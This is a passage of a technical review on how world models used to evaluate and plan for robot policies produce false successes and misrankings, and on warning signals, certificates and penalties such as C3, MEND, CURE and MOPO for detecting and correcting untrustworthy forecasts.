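They report that the world model preserved the rankings. This is true among the three noisy policies, but the first four rows rank tasks rather than policies. Averaged over the four tasks, the original policy succeeded 67% of the time in the simulator and 42% in the world model. The world model scored it below the version with the least noise, which succeeded 9% of the time in the simulator. The difference between the two world-model scores is within the margin of error, but they clearly fail to show the drop of more than 50 percentage points in simulator success.

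In *WorldGym*, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues later tested policies for real robots, including OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X. They found that imagined success correlated with real success and that the model preserved rankings across policy versions, sizes and training checkpoints. Papernotes' summary of the paper gives the correlation as 0.78, which leaves about 40% of the variation in real success unexplained.

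*Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared three policies on a real robot arm, with tasks such as folding towels, stacking objects and closing a laptop. Its model closely tracked how often the policies followed instructions but tended to underestimate how often they completed the task. It was imprecise about collisions and sliding objects, and it sometimes left out the retries that policies often made on the real arm after a failed attempt. Guo and colleagues report that the model ranks policies accurately, but with only three policies, a random ordering would be right one time in six.

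Later studies report closer agreement. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* compares 4,188 imagined rollouts of eight policies with RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-robot results, and reports a correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970. In *Accelerating robot policy evaluation*, Runway studied its own model. It collected more than 16,000 human ratings of 1,450 imagined rollouts and found a correlation of 0.95, also across eight policies.

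Eight policies are still a small sample, and at that size a correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.74 to 0.99. If a model ranks all eight correctly except for swapping the best two, the rank correlation is 0.976, so a value of 0.970 does not guarantee that the model picked the best policy.

The result also depends on which policies the tester includes. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the generated video. OpenVLA's noisy versions are an example of the first problem.

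Pooling many tasks can hide ranking errors too. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reruns the WorldGym test in five world models, with three policies on 17 tasks. It calculates correlations across the tasks for each policy and across all 51 combinations of policy and task. Neither kind of correlation directly measures whether the model picks the right policy for a given task. Suppose policy A succeeds 90% of the time on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, while policy B succeeds 80% and 10% of the time. If the model swaps the two policies' scores on both tasks, it picks the wrong policy each time, but the pooled correlation is still 0.96 because the model scores both policies much higher on the easy task.

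### Why a model predicts success after a bad action

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 configurations of video models for false success. It took robot actions that complete a task and changed them so that the task should fail, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. A model's *failure preservation* is the share of these cases in which its video shows the task failing.

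Most robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations. Yang and colleagues argue that a model can therefore learn to predict a successful video from the scene alone and give too little weight to the action:

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p(video | scene) × (the effect of the action)

Suppose 99% of recorded grasps in similar scenes succeed, so the odds of success are 99 to 1 before the model accounts for the action. The robot then grips a cup too weakly to lift it. The training data contains few weak grips, so the action multiplies the model's odds of failure by only 20. The odds of success become 99 to 20, and the model predicts success 83% of the time. If 20% of the recorded grasps had failed, the odds would start at 4 to 1 and become 4 to 20, and the model would predict success 17% of the time. With more recorded failures, the model could also learn that weak grips always fail,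 and the action would then shift the odds further.

Further training on successes can make the problem worse. After such training on humanoid robot data, the smaller DreamDojo model completed 92% of tasks under ordinary actions, up from 14%, but the share of failures it preserved fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. The last two percentages match 19 and 9 out of 39 cases, so the sample was probably small. The larger model preserved 12.8% of failures both before and after this training.

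Realistic video is a poor guide to whether a model preserves failures. The Happy Horse model kept objects consistent in 92% of tests but preserved only 56.4% of failures, and the CURE study, discussed in the next section, found that video quality does not predict good decisions. Wan 2.1 preserved the most failures, at 87.2%, but annotators in a pilot study rated only 6.9% of its videos physically plausible. Its high score may partly reflect this, because a badly broken video is unlikely to show a recognisable success.

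False successes can coexist with the overall pessimism of the Veo model and Ctrl-World. Some generation errors, such as a vanishing object, turn real successes into imagined failures. Let s be a policy's real success rate, b the share of its real successes that the model turns into failures, and f the share of its real failures that the model turns into successes. The imagined success rate is

s(1 − b) + (1 − s)f

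If b and f are both 0.3, a policy that actually succeeds 90% of the time scores 66%, and one that succeeds 10% of the time scores 34%. The model underrates the good policy and overrates the bad one, much as Quevedo and colleagues found. The ranking stays correct if b and f are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1. It can be wrong if one policy has a much higher f than the others, as policy 4 does in the first table.

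### What broader training data changed

Guo and colleagues trained Ctrl-World on about 76,000 successful and 19,000 failed trajectories. They consider the failures crucial, but their comparisons of model versions do not isolate the effect of including them. They also note that the data lacks many kinds of failure.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, varied the training data directly. They gave six world models 1,750 action sequences covering 50 simulated tasks and ran the same sequences in the simulator to get the true outcomes. The sequences were expert demonstrations, altered demonstrations, demonstrations replayed from the wrong starting state, actions from learned policies, and randomly chosen feasible actions.

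The researchers compared the path of the robot's grippers in each generated video with the true path, and gave visually broken videos a fixed penalty. For models trained only on expert demonstrations, the combined error was the equivalent of 2.2 to 4.8 cm higher on the other sequences than on demonstrations. Adding the wider range of actions, including some that fail, to the training data reduced the overall error of all six models by 19% to 48%. The study measures movement, not task success, so it does not establish whether the models were optimistic or ranked policies correctly.

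Chen and colleagues also trained robot policies on imagined rollouts. They compared Ctrl-World, trained on expert demonstrations, with their own model, WorldSync, which used the broader data and two additional training objectives. Each success rate comes from 25 real trials:

| Task | Before training | With Ctrl-World | With WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Packing a box | 40% | 40% | 60% |
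| Moving bread | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Collecting pens | 72% | 64% | 88% |

Most of these differences on individual tasks could be due to chance. Across all four tasks, however, the WorldSync policies succeeded in 78 of 100 trials and the Ctrl-World policies in 61, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison does not separate the effect of the data from that of the new objectives.

*Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* reports that current architectures struggle to learn how actions cause outcomes, even with extra failures in the training data. The paper's own model processes actions in the same sequence as images and text to give the actions more influence on the prediction.

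An easy way to check whether a model uses the actions it is given is to swap in actions from a different recording. When Singh did this with the walking-robot model RWM-U, its forecast error rose at every forecast length from 1 to 100 steps. A model that ignored its actions would have made the same forecast with either set. A model can still pass this test and predict the wrong consequences.

### Separating forecast errors from scorer errors

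A false success may be the judge's error rather than the world model's. To check, the tester can use the same judge to score real recordings with known outcomes. Quevedo and colleagues tested GPT-4o this way. It correctly classified 95% of successes in LIBERO recordings and 81% in recordings of a real robot, and it rarely classified a failure as a success.

These rates limit how much of the error could have come from the judge. The policy with the least noise succeeded 9% of the time in the simulator but 50% in the world model. If the videos had shown the true outcomes, GPT-4o would have had to mark about 46% of the failures as successes to produce that score. Most of the overestimate therefore probably came from the forecast. On LIBERO-Object, the judge's missed successes would lower the original policy's score only from 72% to about 68%, but its score in the world model was 56%.

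This calculation assumes that the judge is as accurate on generated videos as on real ones. Yang and colleagues checked their automatic judges against human labels of generated videos and found more than 85% agreement. For a direct comparison, a tester can take a real recording, replay its actions in the model from the same first image, and have both people and the judge score the result. The policy must not choose new actions during this test, because it could react to an error in the generated images and make a different attempt. For a recording in which the robot fails, the results point to different faults:

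| Judge on the real recording | Judge on the generated video | People on the generated video | Source of the false success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Success | Success | Forecast |
| Failure | Success | Failure | Judge, on generated images |
| Success | Success | Failure | Judge, on real images too |

Asking the judge several times removes only some of its errors. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a world model, takes the majority of five judgments per rollout. If each judgment were independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. But if the judge misreads a video the same way every time, voting does not help.

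The choice of images matters too. WorldGym's released code and the 2026 rerun show the judge only frames 0, 20 and 40. From these, the judge may be unable to tell whether the robot put an object on a plate or the object appeared there spontaneously. The Gemini team saw objects appear this way in some of Veo's videos.

### Checks on a planner's own predictions

A planner's score may include terms that are not predictions of reward. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, improve a few action sequences by following the gradient of their predicted return. This requires 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's usual planner. Because the search could also follow the model's errors, they subtract a penalty when several value functions disagree. For each predicted state, the penalty is

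0.01 × (average value) × (standard deviation of the values)

With an average value of 50, the penalty is 5 points for a standard deviation of 10 and 0.5 points for a standard deviation of 1. A tester who compares predicted and achieved returns has to leave this penalty out, because a 5-point penalty would cancel a 5-point overestimate and make the model look accurate. The formula works only for positive values, because a negative average turns the penalty into a bonus for disagreement.

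When a plan fails, the tester can also check whether the model predicted the wrong outcome or misjudged an outcome it predicted correctly. *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Uni-Plan, in which one model proposes actions, generates an image of each result and estimates how many steps remain to the goal. To test such a planner, the tester executes the plan one action at a time and compares the predicted images with the real ones. If an image shows the wrong result, the failure involves a *dynamics error*. If the images are right but the planner chose this plan over a better one because it misjudged how many steps remained, the failure is a *value error*. This distinction divides what Jia and colleagues call a scoring failure into two kinds.

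Uni-Plan tries to remove dynamics errors before they affect the plan. It generates several possible images for each action, then infers from each image which action would have caused it. If the inferred action differs from the proposed one, it discards the image. It also checks that no object has disappeared or been duplicated.

In Language Table, a simulated block-moving environment, the full system succeeded on 73% of tasks, compared with 28% for Video Language Planning, an earlier method without the filter. On real object-moving tasks, the success rates were 63% and 43%. The two systems also use different underlying models, so the gain may not come entirely from the filter.

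The advantage was smaller on two navigation tasks from World-in-World, a benchmark in which agents propose action sequences, simulate them and choose one. Uni-Plan succeeded 61% of the time at identifying objects, compared with 57% for the earlier method, and 43% of the time at finding a place shown in a photograph, compared with 39%. These rates measure the whole system, so we can't tell from them whether its forecasts were optimistic or ranked the options correctly.

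The filter itself could cause false successes. Suppose the action is "move the green cube to the yellow star", but the gripper would drop the cube halfway. A correct image would show the cube far from the star, and the model might infer a different action from it. Uni-Plan would then discard the correct image and keep one in which the move succeeds.

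## Detecting an untrustworthy prediction before acting on it

The comparisons in the last section need a real outcome, which a planner doesn't have until it acts. Before acting, it needs a warning signal, a number it can compute for each forecast to decide whether to trust it. The plan's predicted value can't serve as this signal because, as *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) points out, a learned value measures how desirable a plan is, not whether the agent can execute it. A plan with an impossible first step can therefore get the best score.

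A warning signal can miss a bad forecast or raise a false alarm on a good one, and moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with one number, the AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad forecast gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the scores of good and bad forecasts follow bell curves of equal width, a signal with an AUROC of 0.80 catches only 46% of bad forecasts when its threshold is set to stop 10% of good ones. A signal with an AUROC of 0.94 catches 82% while stopping the same share of good forecasts.

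### Disagreement in an ensemble

Disagreement in an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. Abbas and colleagues showed this in a curve-fitting test with networks that were too small, and they also measured the effect on planning. Their agent learned to swing up a two-link arm, updating its values with imagined rollouts of several lengths. Rollouts from a network with 64 or 128 hidden units could speed up learning, but rollouts from one with 16 or 4 badly damaged it.

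They then gave less weight to rollouts with uncertain predictions. If u_h is the total predicted variance over the first h steps, the h-step rollout gets a weight proportional to

exp(−u_h / τ),

where τ sets how sharply the weight falls and was 0.1 in these experiments. With total variances of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.45 after one, two and three steps, the weights are 72%, 27% and 1%.

When the variance came from a network trained to predict its own errors, even the 4-unit model helped the agent learn faster than it did without a model. When it came from disagreement in an ensemble, the agent did about as well early on, but its performance consistently collapsed later in training. Abbas and colleagues suggest this happened because the members had converged on similar wrong predictions. Combining the two sources, in an ensemble of 20 networks that each predicted a variance, tracked the true error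 more closely than either source alone throughout training.

Training several copies of a large video model is usually too expensive, so Mei and colleagues approximated an ensemble by generating several videos from one model and measuring how much they varied. This variance correlated with the error at 0.42. But a mistake the model makes every time produces no variance, and real randomness in the world produces variance even when the model is right.

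### Distance from the training data

A planner can also measure how far the current state and action are from their nearest neighbours in the training data. This distance doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it can flag regions where the model is confidently wrong. But distance between features may not reflect what matters physically. A gripper one millimetre from a cup is a close neighbour of a gripper touching it, but contact changes what happens next. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) found that distance predicted failures less well than signals from inside the model in a test on 200 simulated tasks.

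### Confidence probes and the density of latent states

Mei and colleagues use a method called C3 to estimate confidence for each small part of a video frame. A small network called a probe, trained with the Brier score, makes these estimates from the video model's internal features and the robot's action.

These probabilities were about right on average, but in the worst confidence range they were off by about 17 percentage points, both on the DROID dataset and in the trials with unfamiliar conditions. On Bridge, another robot dataset, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 for a probe trained for one tolerance and −0.17 for one that accepts any tolerance. In the comparison with repeated sampling, C3's correlation was slightly weaker (−0.36 versus 0.42 for sampling), but C3 needs only one video.

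C3 can show where a video has gone wrong. In one example, it gave low confidence to a green object that suddenly appeared in the gripper. A planner still has to turn the confidence map into a decision, and averaging the map could be misleading. A blurry background lowers the average but may not matter, while one wrong patch at the gripper can determine whether the grasp succeeds. Mei and colleagues also note that the theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution, and that the probe can fail to track uncertain regions in long videos.

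Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, measure instead how plausible the predicted latent state is as a successor to the current one. They take real transitions, add noise to the next state, and train a network to point back towards the clean state. At run time, this network receives the world model's prediction. If the network points strongly away from the predicted state, that state is unlikely. The warning score is

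D = ‖s(ẑ | z)‖²,

where z is the current state, ẑ is the predicted next state and s is the network's output. Alrasheed and colleagues then rescale D using its average and spread on predictions known to be correct, so the method needs some checked predictions even though its training needs no error labels.

MEND detected bad predictions with an AUROC of 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze, two navigation tasks. A single Gaussian fitted to valid states scored 0.65 and 0.63. A prediction counted as bad if its error was above the median, so half of all predictions were bad by definition. MEND also located the errors within the image fairly well, even deep into a rollout. Correcting the prediction by one step in the direction given by the network reduced the error by 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze, but the researchers did not test whether this improved planning.

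MEND's score ignores the action and misses any error that leads to another valid state. For example, if the planned action is a push to the left and the model predicts that the cup slides right, the predicted state may still be ordinary. The researchers tried to catch such mismatches by inferring the action from the predicted transition and comparing it with the real one, but this did no better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.49). They explain that the world model receives the action as an input, so even its bad predictions tend to be consistent with it.

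### Reconstruction tests for diffusion plans

A diffusion planner can check a finished plan by adding noise to it and letting the model restore it. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, call the average distance between the original and restored plans the *restoration gap*:

gap(plan) = E‖plan − restore(plan + noise)‖

Suppose a robot can pass a pillar one metre to the left (−1) or one metre to the right (+1), and the model has learned both routes. A plan through the pillar is at 0. Restoring it always moves it to one of the two routes, so its gap is 1. A valid plan at +1 usually returns to +1 and has a gap near 0. With very heavy noise, though, the valid plan ends up at −1 half the time. Its average gap is then also 1, so the test can't distinguish the two plans.

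Lee and colleagues prove that some threshold keeps both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate below 2δ, for a chosen δ. The proof assumes that the model's score, which measures how strongly it pulls a plan towards likelier ones, is at most C in size for every feasible plan and at least C + Δ for every infeasible one. For a plan of 1,000 numbers and error rates of at most 2%, Δ must be at least 131/σ, where σ is the size of the added noise. The guarantee therefore requires the scores of feasible and infeasible plans to be well separated already, which a tester can't confirm without labelled plans. In a large simulated maze, plans that passed through walls did tend to have larger gaps.

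The researchers also trained a network to predict the gap and used it to steer the planner towards plans with small gaps. This raised the score in the large maze from 123.5 to 135.4. But when they let the planner search harder, performance fell because the search found plans whose gaps the network wrongly predicted to be small. An extra penalty on the network's most suspicious patterns prevented this and raised the score to 143.9. A planner can exploit errors in a warning signal just as it exploits errors in a world model, so it's safer to keep at least one check that the search doesn't use.

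A newer version tests long plans that a model assembles from short overlapping segments. If one segment turns left at a junction and the next turns right, averaging them can send the plan through the wall. Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* that only 15% to 60% of an earlier method's plans for a giant maze avoided the walls, depending on the task. Their test estimates the clean plan with a single denoising step.

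A weighted sum of reconstruction errors over all noise levels is provably at least as large as −log p, where p is the probability density that the model gives the plan. A small sum guarantees that this density is high, but a large sum doesn't prove that it is low. In practice, the method uses only one noise level, which loses the guarantee. Two segments can also reconstruct well separately but fail to match where they meet, so the method needs a second check on the overlaps.

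Both tests compare the plan only with what the model has learned. If the model wrongly learned that a locked door opens, a plan that goes through the door will pass both tests. A feasible plan may also fail the tests if it is unusual.

### Where hallucinations arise in a world model

Hansen and Wang studied errors at each stage of a world model with 350 million parameters. They trained it on 200 simulated tasks and kept 10 others for testing. An encoder turns each image into a latent state, a dynamics model predicts the next state from the action, and a decoder turns states back into images. Each stage can fail in its own way:

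- The encoder and decoder may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from the training data. The forecast is then wrong before the first step.
- The dynamics model may ignore the action and predict a plausible video that would look much the same whatever the agent did.
- Over several steps, a rollout may include impossible events. In Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

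They propose three signals that need no labels or extra training. The *round-trip residual* decodes a predicted state into an image, encodes the image again, and measures how far the result is from the original state:

u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

*Flow instability* measures how much the predicted state still changes during the last denoising steps. *Seed variance* measures how much predictions differ when the model starts from different noise. Both rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the usual amount of motion.

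On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's rank correlation with rollout quality had an absolute value of about 0.80. The table gives AUROCs for two kinds of failure. A rollout counts as diverging if it is no more accurate than repeating the last real frame.

| Signal | Ignored actions | Diverging rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Flow instability | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Seed variance | 0.87 | 0.93 |
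| Scene motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance from training data | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of training frames | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Hansen and Wang aggregated these results by task, so the results mainly show how well a signal identifies unreliable tasks, not single bad forecasts. Scene motion alone identified diverging rollouts as well as the three signals did. When a scene barely moves, it is hard to predict the next frame better than by repeating the last one, so some of these alarms may only reflect a still scene.

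Every signal predicted both kinds of failure, so a high value doesn't reveal which stage is at fault, but more direct checks can. Comparing the current camera image with its reconstruction tests the encoder and decoder without any forecast. Reconstruction quality fell from 38 decibels on familiar tasks to 17 on new ones. Shuffling the actions, as in Singh's test of the walking robot, shows whether the dynamics model uses them.

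Hansen and Wang argue that all three failures come mainly from gaps in the training data. Sampling every task equally often, instead of every frame, improved rollouts by 0.88 decibels and made the model more sensitive to actions. For the 10 new tasks, they collected 50 trajectories per task in several ways, retrained the model, and used it for planning:

| Source of new data | Planning score (0 to 1) |
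|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions with a high predicted round-trip residual | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

Collecting data where the warning signal was high achieved 90% of the expert's score without an expert. Random actions lowered the planning score even though they made the forecasts much more accurate. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be noise.

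### CURE: a certificate based on support

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* presents CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore), which combines the model's error with how well the training data cover the planner's choices. For each scene x and action a, it calculates a support weight:

α(x, a) = (planner's probability of a) / (probability of a in the recorded data)

A weight of 100 means that the planner takes the action 100 times as often as the recorded policy did. The regret is then at most

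ε · ‖α* − α‖ + E[û(x, a*) − û(x, planner)]

Here ε is the typical error in predicted reward on the recorded data, excluding error shared by all actions. α* is the support weight of the best possible policy, a* is the best action, and û is the predicted reward. The double bars denote the root mean square over the recorded data. The second term is zero or negative for a planner that always picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

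Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so the certificate compares the planner with each fixed action b:

Cert_b = (predicted gain over b) − ε · ‖α_b − α‖

The model passes if this number is above −τ for every b, where τ is the regret the user will tolerate.

Suppose a robot can push a cup from the left or the right. The planner always pushes from the right, where the predicted reward is 0.30 higher, and ε is 0.05. If p is the share of recorded pushes that came from the right, the support term is √(1/p + 1/(1 − p)).

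| Recorded pushes from the right | Support term | Penalty | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the first case passes and the second fails, although the model makes the same prediction in both. Halving the model's error to 0.025 would raise the second certificate to 0.05, so either better data or a better model could make the second case pass.

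The certificate requires that the recorded clips be independent and that no hidden factor influenced both the recorded action and the outcome. For example, if the person who recorded the pushes chose the right side only for light cups, and the camera can't show a cup's weight, the estimated benefit of that side will be wrong. The certificate also requires accurate estimates of the recorded policy's probabilities and the model's error, and a planner that chooses one action from a known set for the whole clip.

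Passing a test also gives only a limited guarantee. The test for a whole model only compares it with always taking the same action. The test for single decisions limits regret to τ only among actions with enough support, so an untried action could still be better. It also uses the model's average error, but the error in a particular scene may be larger.

The researchers tested CURE on a simulated ball, a simulated robot arm, and Language-Table, the last both in simulation and on real videos. To vary support, they had the recorded policy depart from its default action in 25% of clips for high support, 5% for partial and 0.5% for low. They scaled regret so that the best action scores 0 and a random one scores 1. For the real videos, a separate model had to estimate the outcomes of actions the robot never took.

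In the Language-Table simulation, 22% of decisions passed the certificate. Their regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. The 22% of decisions with the best video quality, measured by PSNR, had higher regret than the rest (0.49 versus 0.26). PSNR compares a generated video with the real one, so a planner couldn't calculate it before acting. On a simulated pushing task, regret was 0.07 for certified decisions and 0.38 for the others.

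The certificate's rank correlation with regret was −0.67 overall but −0.40 within a single trained model, so part of its success comes from separating well-supported models from poorly supported ones. PSNR had almost no correlation with regret within a model (−0.03). On CogVideoX-2B, a much larger video model, regret was 0.016 for certified decisions and 0.245 for the rest.

If the certificate fails, CURE uses the certificate's parts to choose a remedy. One remedy, *upweighting*, retrains the model with more weight on rarely recorded actions. In the Language-Table simulation, upweighting lowered regret at partial support from 0.25 to 0.17. Regret fell to 0.14 when the retraining also concentrated on the planner's own choices. At low support, regret stayed at about 0.72, although upweighting helped at low support in two other settings.

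The benefit of more search also depended on support. At partial support, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 cut the upweighted model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18. At low support, the standard model's regret went from 0.75 to 0.77 with the same increase in candidates. The certificate passed 37% of decisions at high support, 25% at partial support and 4% at low support, so it could indicate where extra search would be worthwhile.

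At low support, new data helped most. The researchers collected 300 new clips in different ways and retrained the model each time:

| Where the new clips came from | Regret |
|---|---|
| No new clips | 0.73 |
| Actions with missing support (CURE) | 0.30 |
| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| The model's top-ranked action | 0.34 |
| Actions where the model was most uncertain | 0.38 |
| More data from the recorded policy | 0.38 |
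| The planner's usual choices | 0.41 |

The usual remedy for limited support is pessimism, which scores each action by a low estimate of its reward. The next table compares CURE's results with those of several pessimistic rules, averaged over four settings. At low support, every method had the 300 new clips.

| Method | Low support | Partial support | High support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no pessimism | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
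| Lower bound based on counts | 0.495 | 0.297 | 0.152 |
| Average minus a multiple of the spread | 0.462 | 0.276 | 0.146 |
| Worst imagined rollout | 0.460 | 0.279 | 0.146 |
| Lower bound from ten models | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
| CURE, 4 rollouts per action | 0.385 | 0.192 | 0.121 |
| CURE, 16 rollouts per action | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

CURE had 10% to 25% less regret than the best pessimistic rule, the ensemble of ten models. But the pessimistic rules used only four rollouts per action, and when both approaches use the same number, CURE's advantage at high support almost disappears. The two can be combined, because pessimism changes the decision rule while CURE changes the model and its data.

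### Unfamiliar scenes and untried actions

CURE argues that a model's own uncertainty is unreliable where it has no data, because generative models can be confident far from their training examples. C3, MEND and the signals of Hansen and Wang all rely on the model's behaviour or on another network trained on similar data.

The evidence for these signals comes mostly from unfamiliar scenes. C3 stayed fairly well calibrated when Mei and colleagues changed the lighting, the background or the look of the gripper, but they avoided noticeably changing how the robot moved. In Hansen and Wang's 10 new tasks, the average round-trip residual was 3.9 before they retrained the whole model on the new data and between 1.0 and 1.5 afterward. Before retraining, the encoder had not been trained on those environments, so its inputs were unusual.

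CURE's low-support tests pair familiar scenes with actions that the recorded policy almost never took. The image looks ordinary, and the model can generate a sharp video of what normally happens. In these cases, the evidence favours CURE's view. Collecting data where the model was most uncertain reduced regret no more than collecting more of the same data. The three pessimistic rules that used a single model also did worse than the standard model at every level of support.

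Internal signals can still be useful. Using disagreement among ten models reduced regret, and Hansen and Wang's residual was a good guide for collecting data. The main CURE experiments compare the certificate with video quality, not with C3, MEND or the round-trip residual. CURE also needs the recorded policy's probabilities for a known set of actions, which are hard to estimate for long sequences of continuous movements. A cautious planner would use a support check to detect untried actions and an internal signal to detect unfamiliar scenes, and would stop if it detected either.

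### Setting the alarm threshold

If the warning signal is a calibrated probability p that the forecast is bad, the threshold follows from two costs. Let M be the cost of acting on a bad forecast and F the cost of stopping for a good one. Stopping is better when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

If a planner loses 1 point for stopping needlessly and 50 for acting on a bad forecast, it should stop whenever the probability that the forecast is bad is above 2%. If acting on a bad forecast loses only 5 points, the threshold rises to 17%.

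Most of the signals in this section are scores, not probabilities. A tester then has to try different thresholds on held-out forecasts with known outcomes and calculate the average cost of each:

(share of bad forecasts) × (miss rate) × M + (share of good forecasts) × (false-alarm rate) × F

Suppose 5% of forecasts are bad and the detector has an AUROC of 0.80, with the same bell curves as before. Each false alarm loses 1 point.

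| False-alarm rate | Bad forecasts caught | Cost per 100 forecasts if a miss costs 50 | Cost per 100 forecasts if a miss costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (never stop) | 0% | 250 | 25 |
| 1% | 13% | 219 | 23 |
| 10% | 46% | 144 | 23 |
| 30% | 75% | 92 | 35 |
| 60% | 93% | 76 | 59 |
| 100% (always stop) | 100% | 95 | 95 |

When missing a bad forecast carries a high penalty, the best threshold in the table stops 60% of good forecasts, and its total penalty is only a fifth lower than that of always stopping. When the penalty for a miss is low, the detector is barely better than having no alarm. The right threshold also depends on how common bad forecasts are, so a threshold tuned on MEND's test data, where half the predictions counted as bad, would be wrong for a robot whose forecasts are usually right.

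The detector should be tested on held-out forecasts that the planner would choose. Suppose ten of 1,000 candidate plans have predicted scores that are far too high, and the detector independently has a 20% chance of missing each one. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and the planner will then pick one of them because it has the highest score.

Researchers can use a simulator to measure directly how much false alarms worsen decisions. In *ExecDiffuser*, Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026) present a driving planner that rejects candidate paths if they leave the drivable area or lead to a predicted collision. If it rejects all of them, the car performs a fixed emergency manoeuvre. To evaluate the planner's choices, the researchers copied the simulator's state and drove every candidate for eight seconds, including the rejected ones. The performance gap between the best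 candidate and the chosen one therefore includes any loss from rejecting good paths.

The same test showed that better candidates don't guarantee better decisions. With an older selection rule, improving the candidates raised the score of the best one from 90.33 to 91.36, but the score of the chosen path fell from 89.82 to 89.64.

Flagging a prediction as untrustworthy is less disruptive if the agent can check the doubtful fact instead of giving up. Qu (2026), in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, describes an agent for household tasks that keeps observed facts separate from predicted ones. It checks a fact, such as whether a microwave is open, when its uncertainty is high or the predicted probability is close to 50%. Confident predictions can rule out plans, but the agent commits to a plan only if observed facts, or facts that follow from them, meet all the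 plan's requirements.

Qu proves that, however poor the world model is, the chosen plan is feasible with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the error rates of the agent's observations. For example, if the agent relies on three observations that are each wrong at most 1% of the time, the probability is at least 97%. The proof assumes that the rules for checking a plan are correct. A bad prediction can still make the agent discard a good plan, which makes the search less efficient but does not affect whether the chosen plan is safe to try.

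## Choosing a correction

A correction helps only if it addresses the fault behind the bad choices. If a planner exploits actions that are rare in the data, developers can penalise those actions or collect more data on them. If a sampler draws outcomes in the wrong proportions, reweighting them may be enough. If forecasts go wrong after a few steps, the agent may only need to observe and replan sooner.

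### Penalising uncertain options

Penalties come mainly from offline reinforcement learning. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every imagined reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the networks in an ensemble value option A at 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and agree that option B is worth 2. If u is the standard deviation, A's penalised score is 10 − 4λ, so the planner switches to B once λ exceeds 2. Whether it should switch depends on A's true value:

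| λ | A's score | Choice | Regret if A is worth −1 | Regret if A is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | A | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | A | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | B | 0 | 4 |

The forecasts are the same in both cases, so no single λ gives the right choice in both. If these are the only two possibilities, B is the better choice when the probability that A is worth −1 exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. If every network leaves out the same loss, u is zero and no λ changes the choice.

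Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's penalised return never exceeds its true return if u is never smaller than the model's error and λ is large enough. The required λ can be very large, for example 99 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and u is the share of probability the model assigns to the wrong outcomes. A 1% error then subtracts 0.99 from a step's reward, which is at most 1. In practice, MOPO estimates u from the variance its networks predict, which also includes randomness in the environment, and the proof does not cover this estimate.

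*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) uses a hard limit instead. It classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown, and any unknown pair sends the imagined agent to a state called HALT, where it receives a large negative reward forever. The bound on regret depends on when the best policy would first reach an unknown pair. With γ = 0.99, reaching one at step 100 adds 37% as much to the bound as reaching one immediately. MOPO's softer penalty allows a few risky steps if the agent then returns to familiar states.

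Later methods mostly changed how they measure uncertainty. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) lists SUMO, which uses distances to neighbouring data points; Count-MORL, which uses estimated counts of states and actions; and MOBILE, which checks whether the models' value updates are consistent. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two older ideas by applying a soft penalty in known regions and ending the rollout in unknown ones. On 12 simulated locomotion datasets from the D4RL benchmark, MOPO averages 70.3 points, MOBILE 80.0 and SUMO 81.5.

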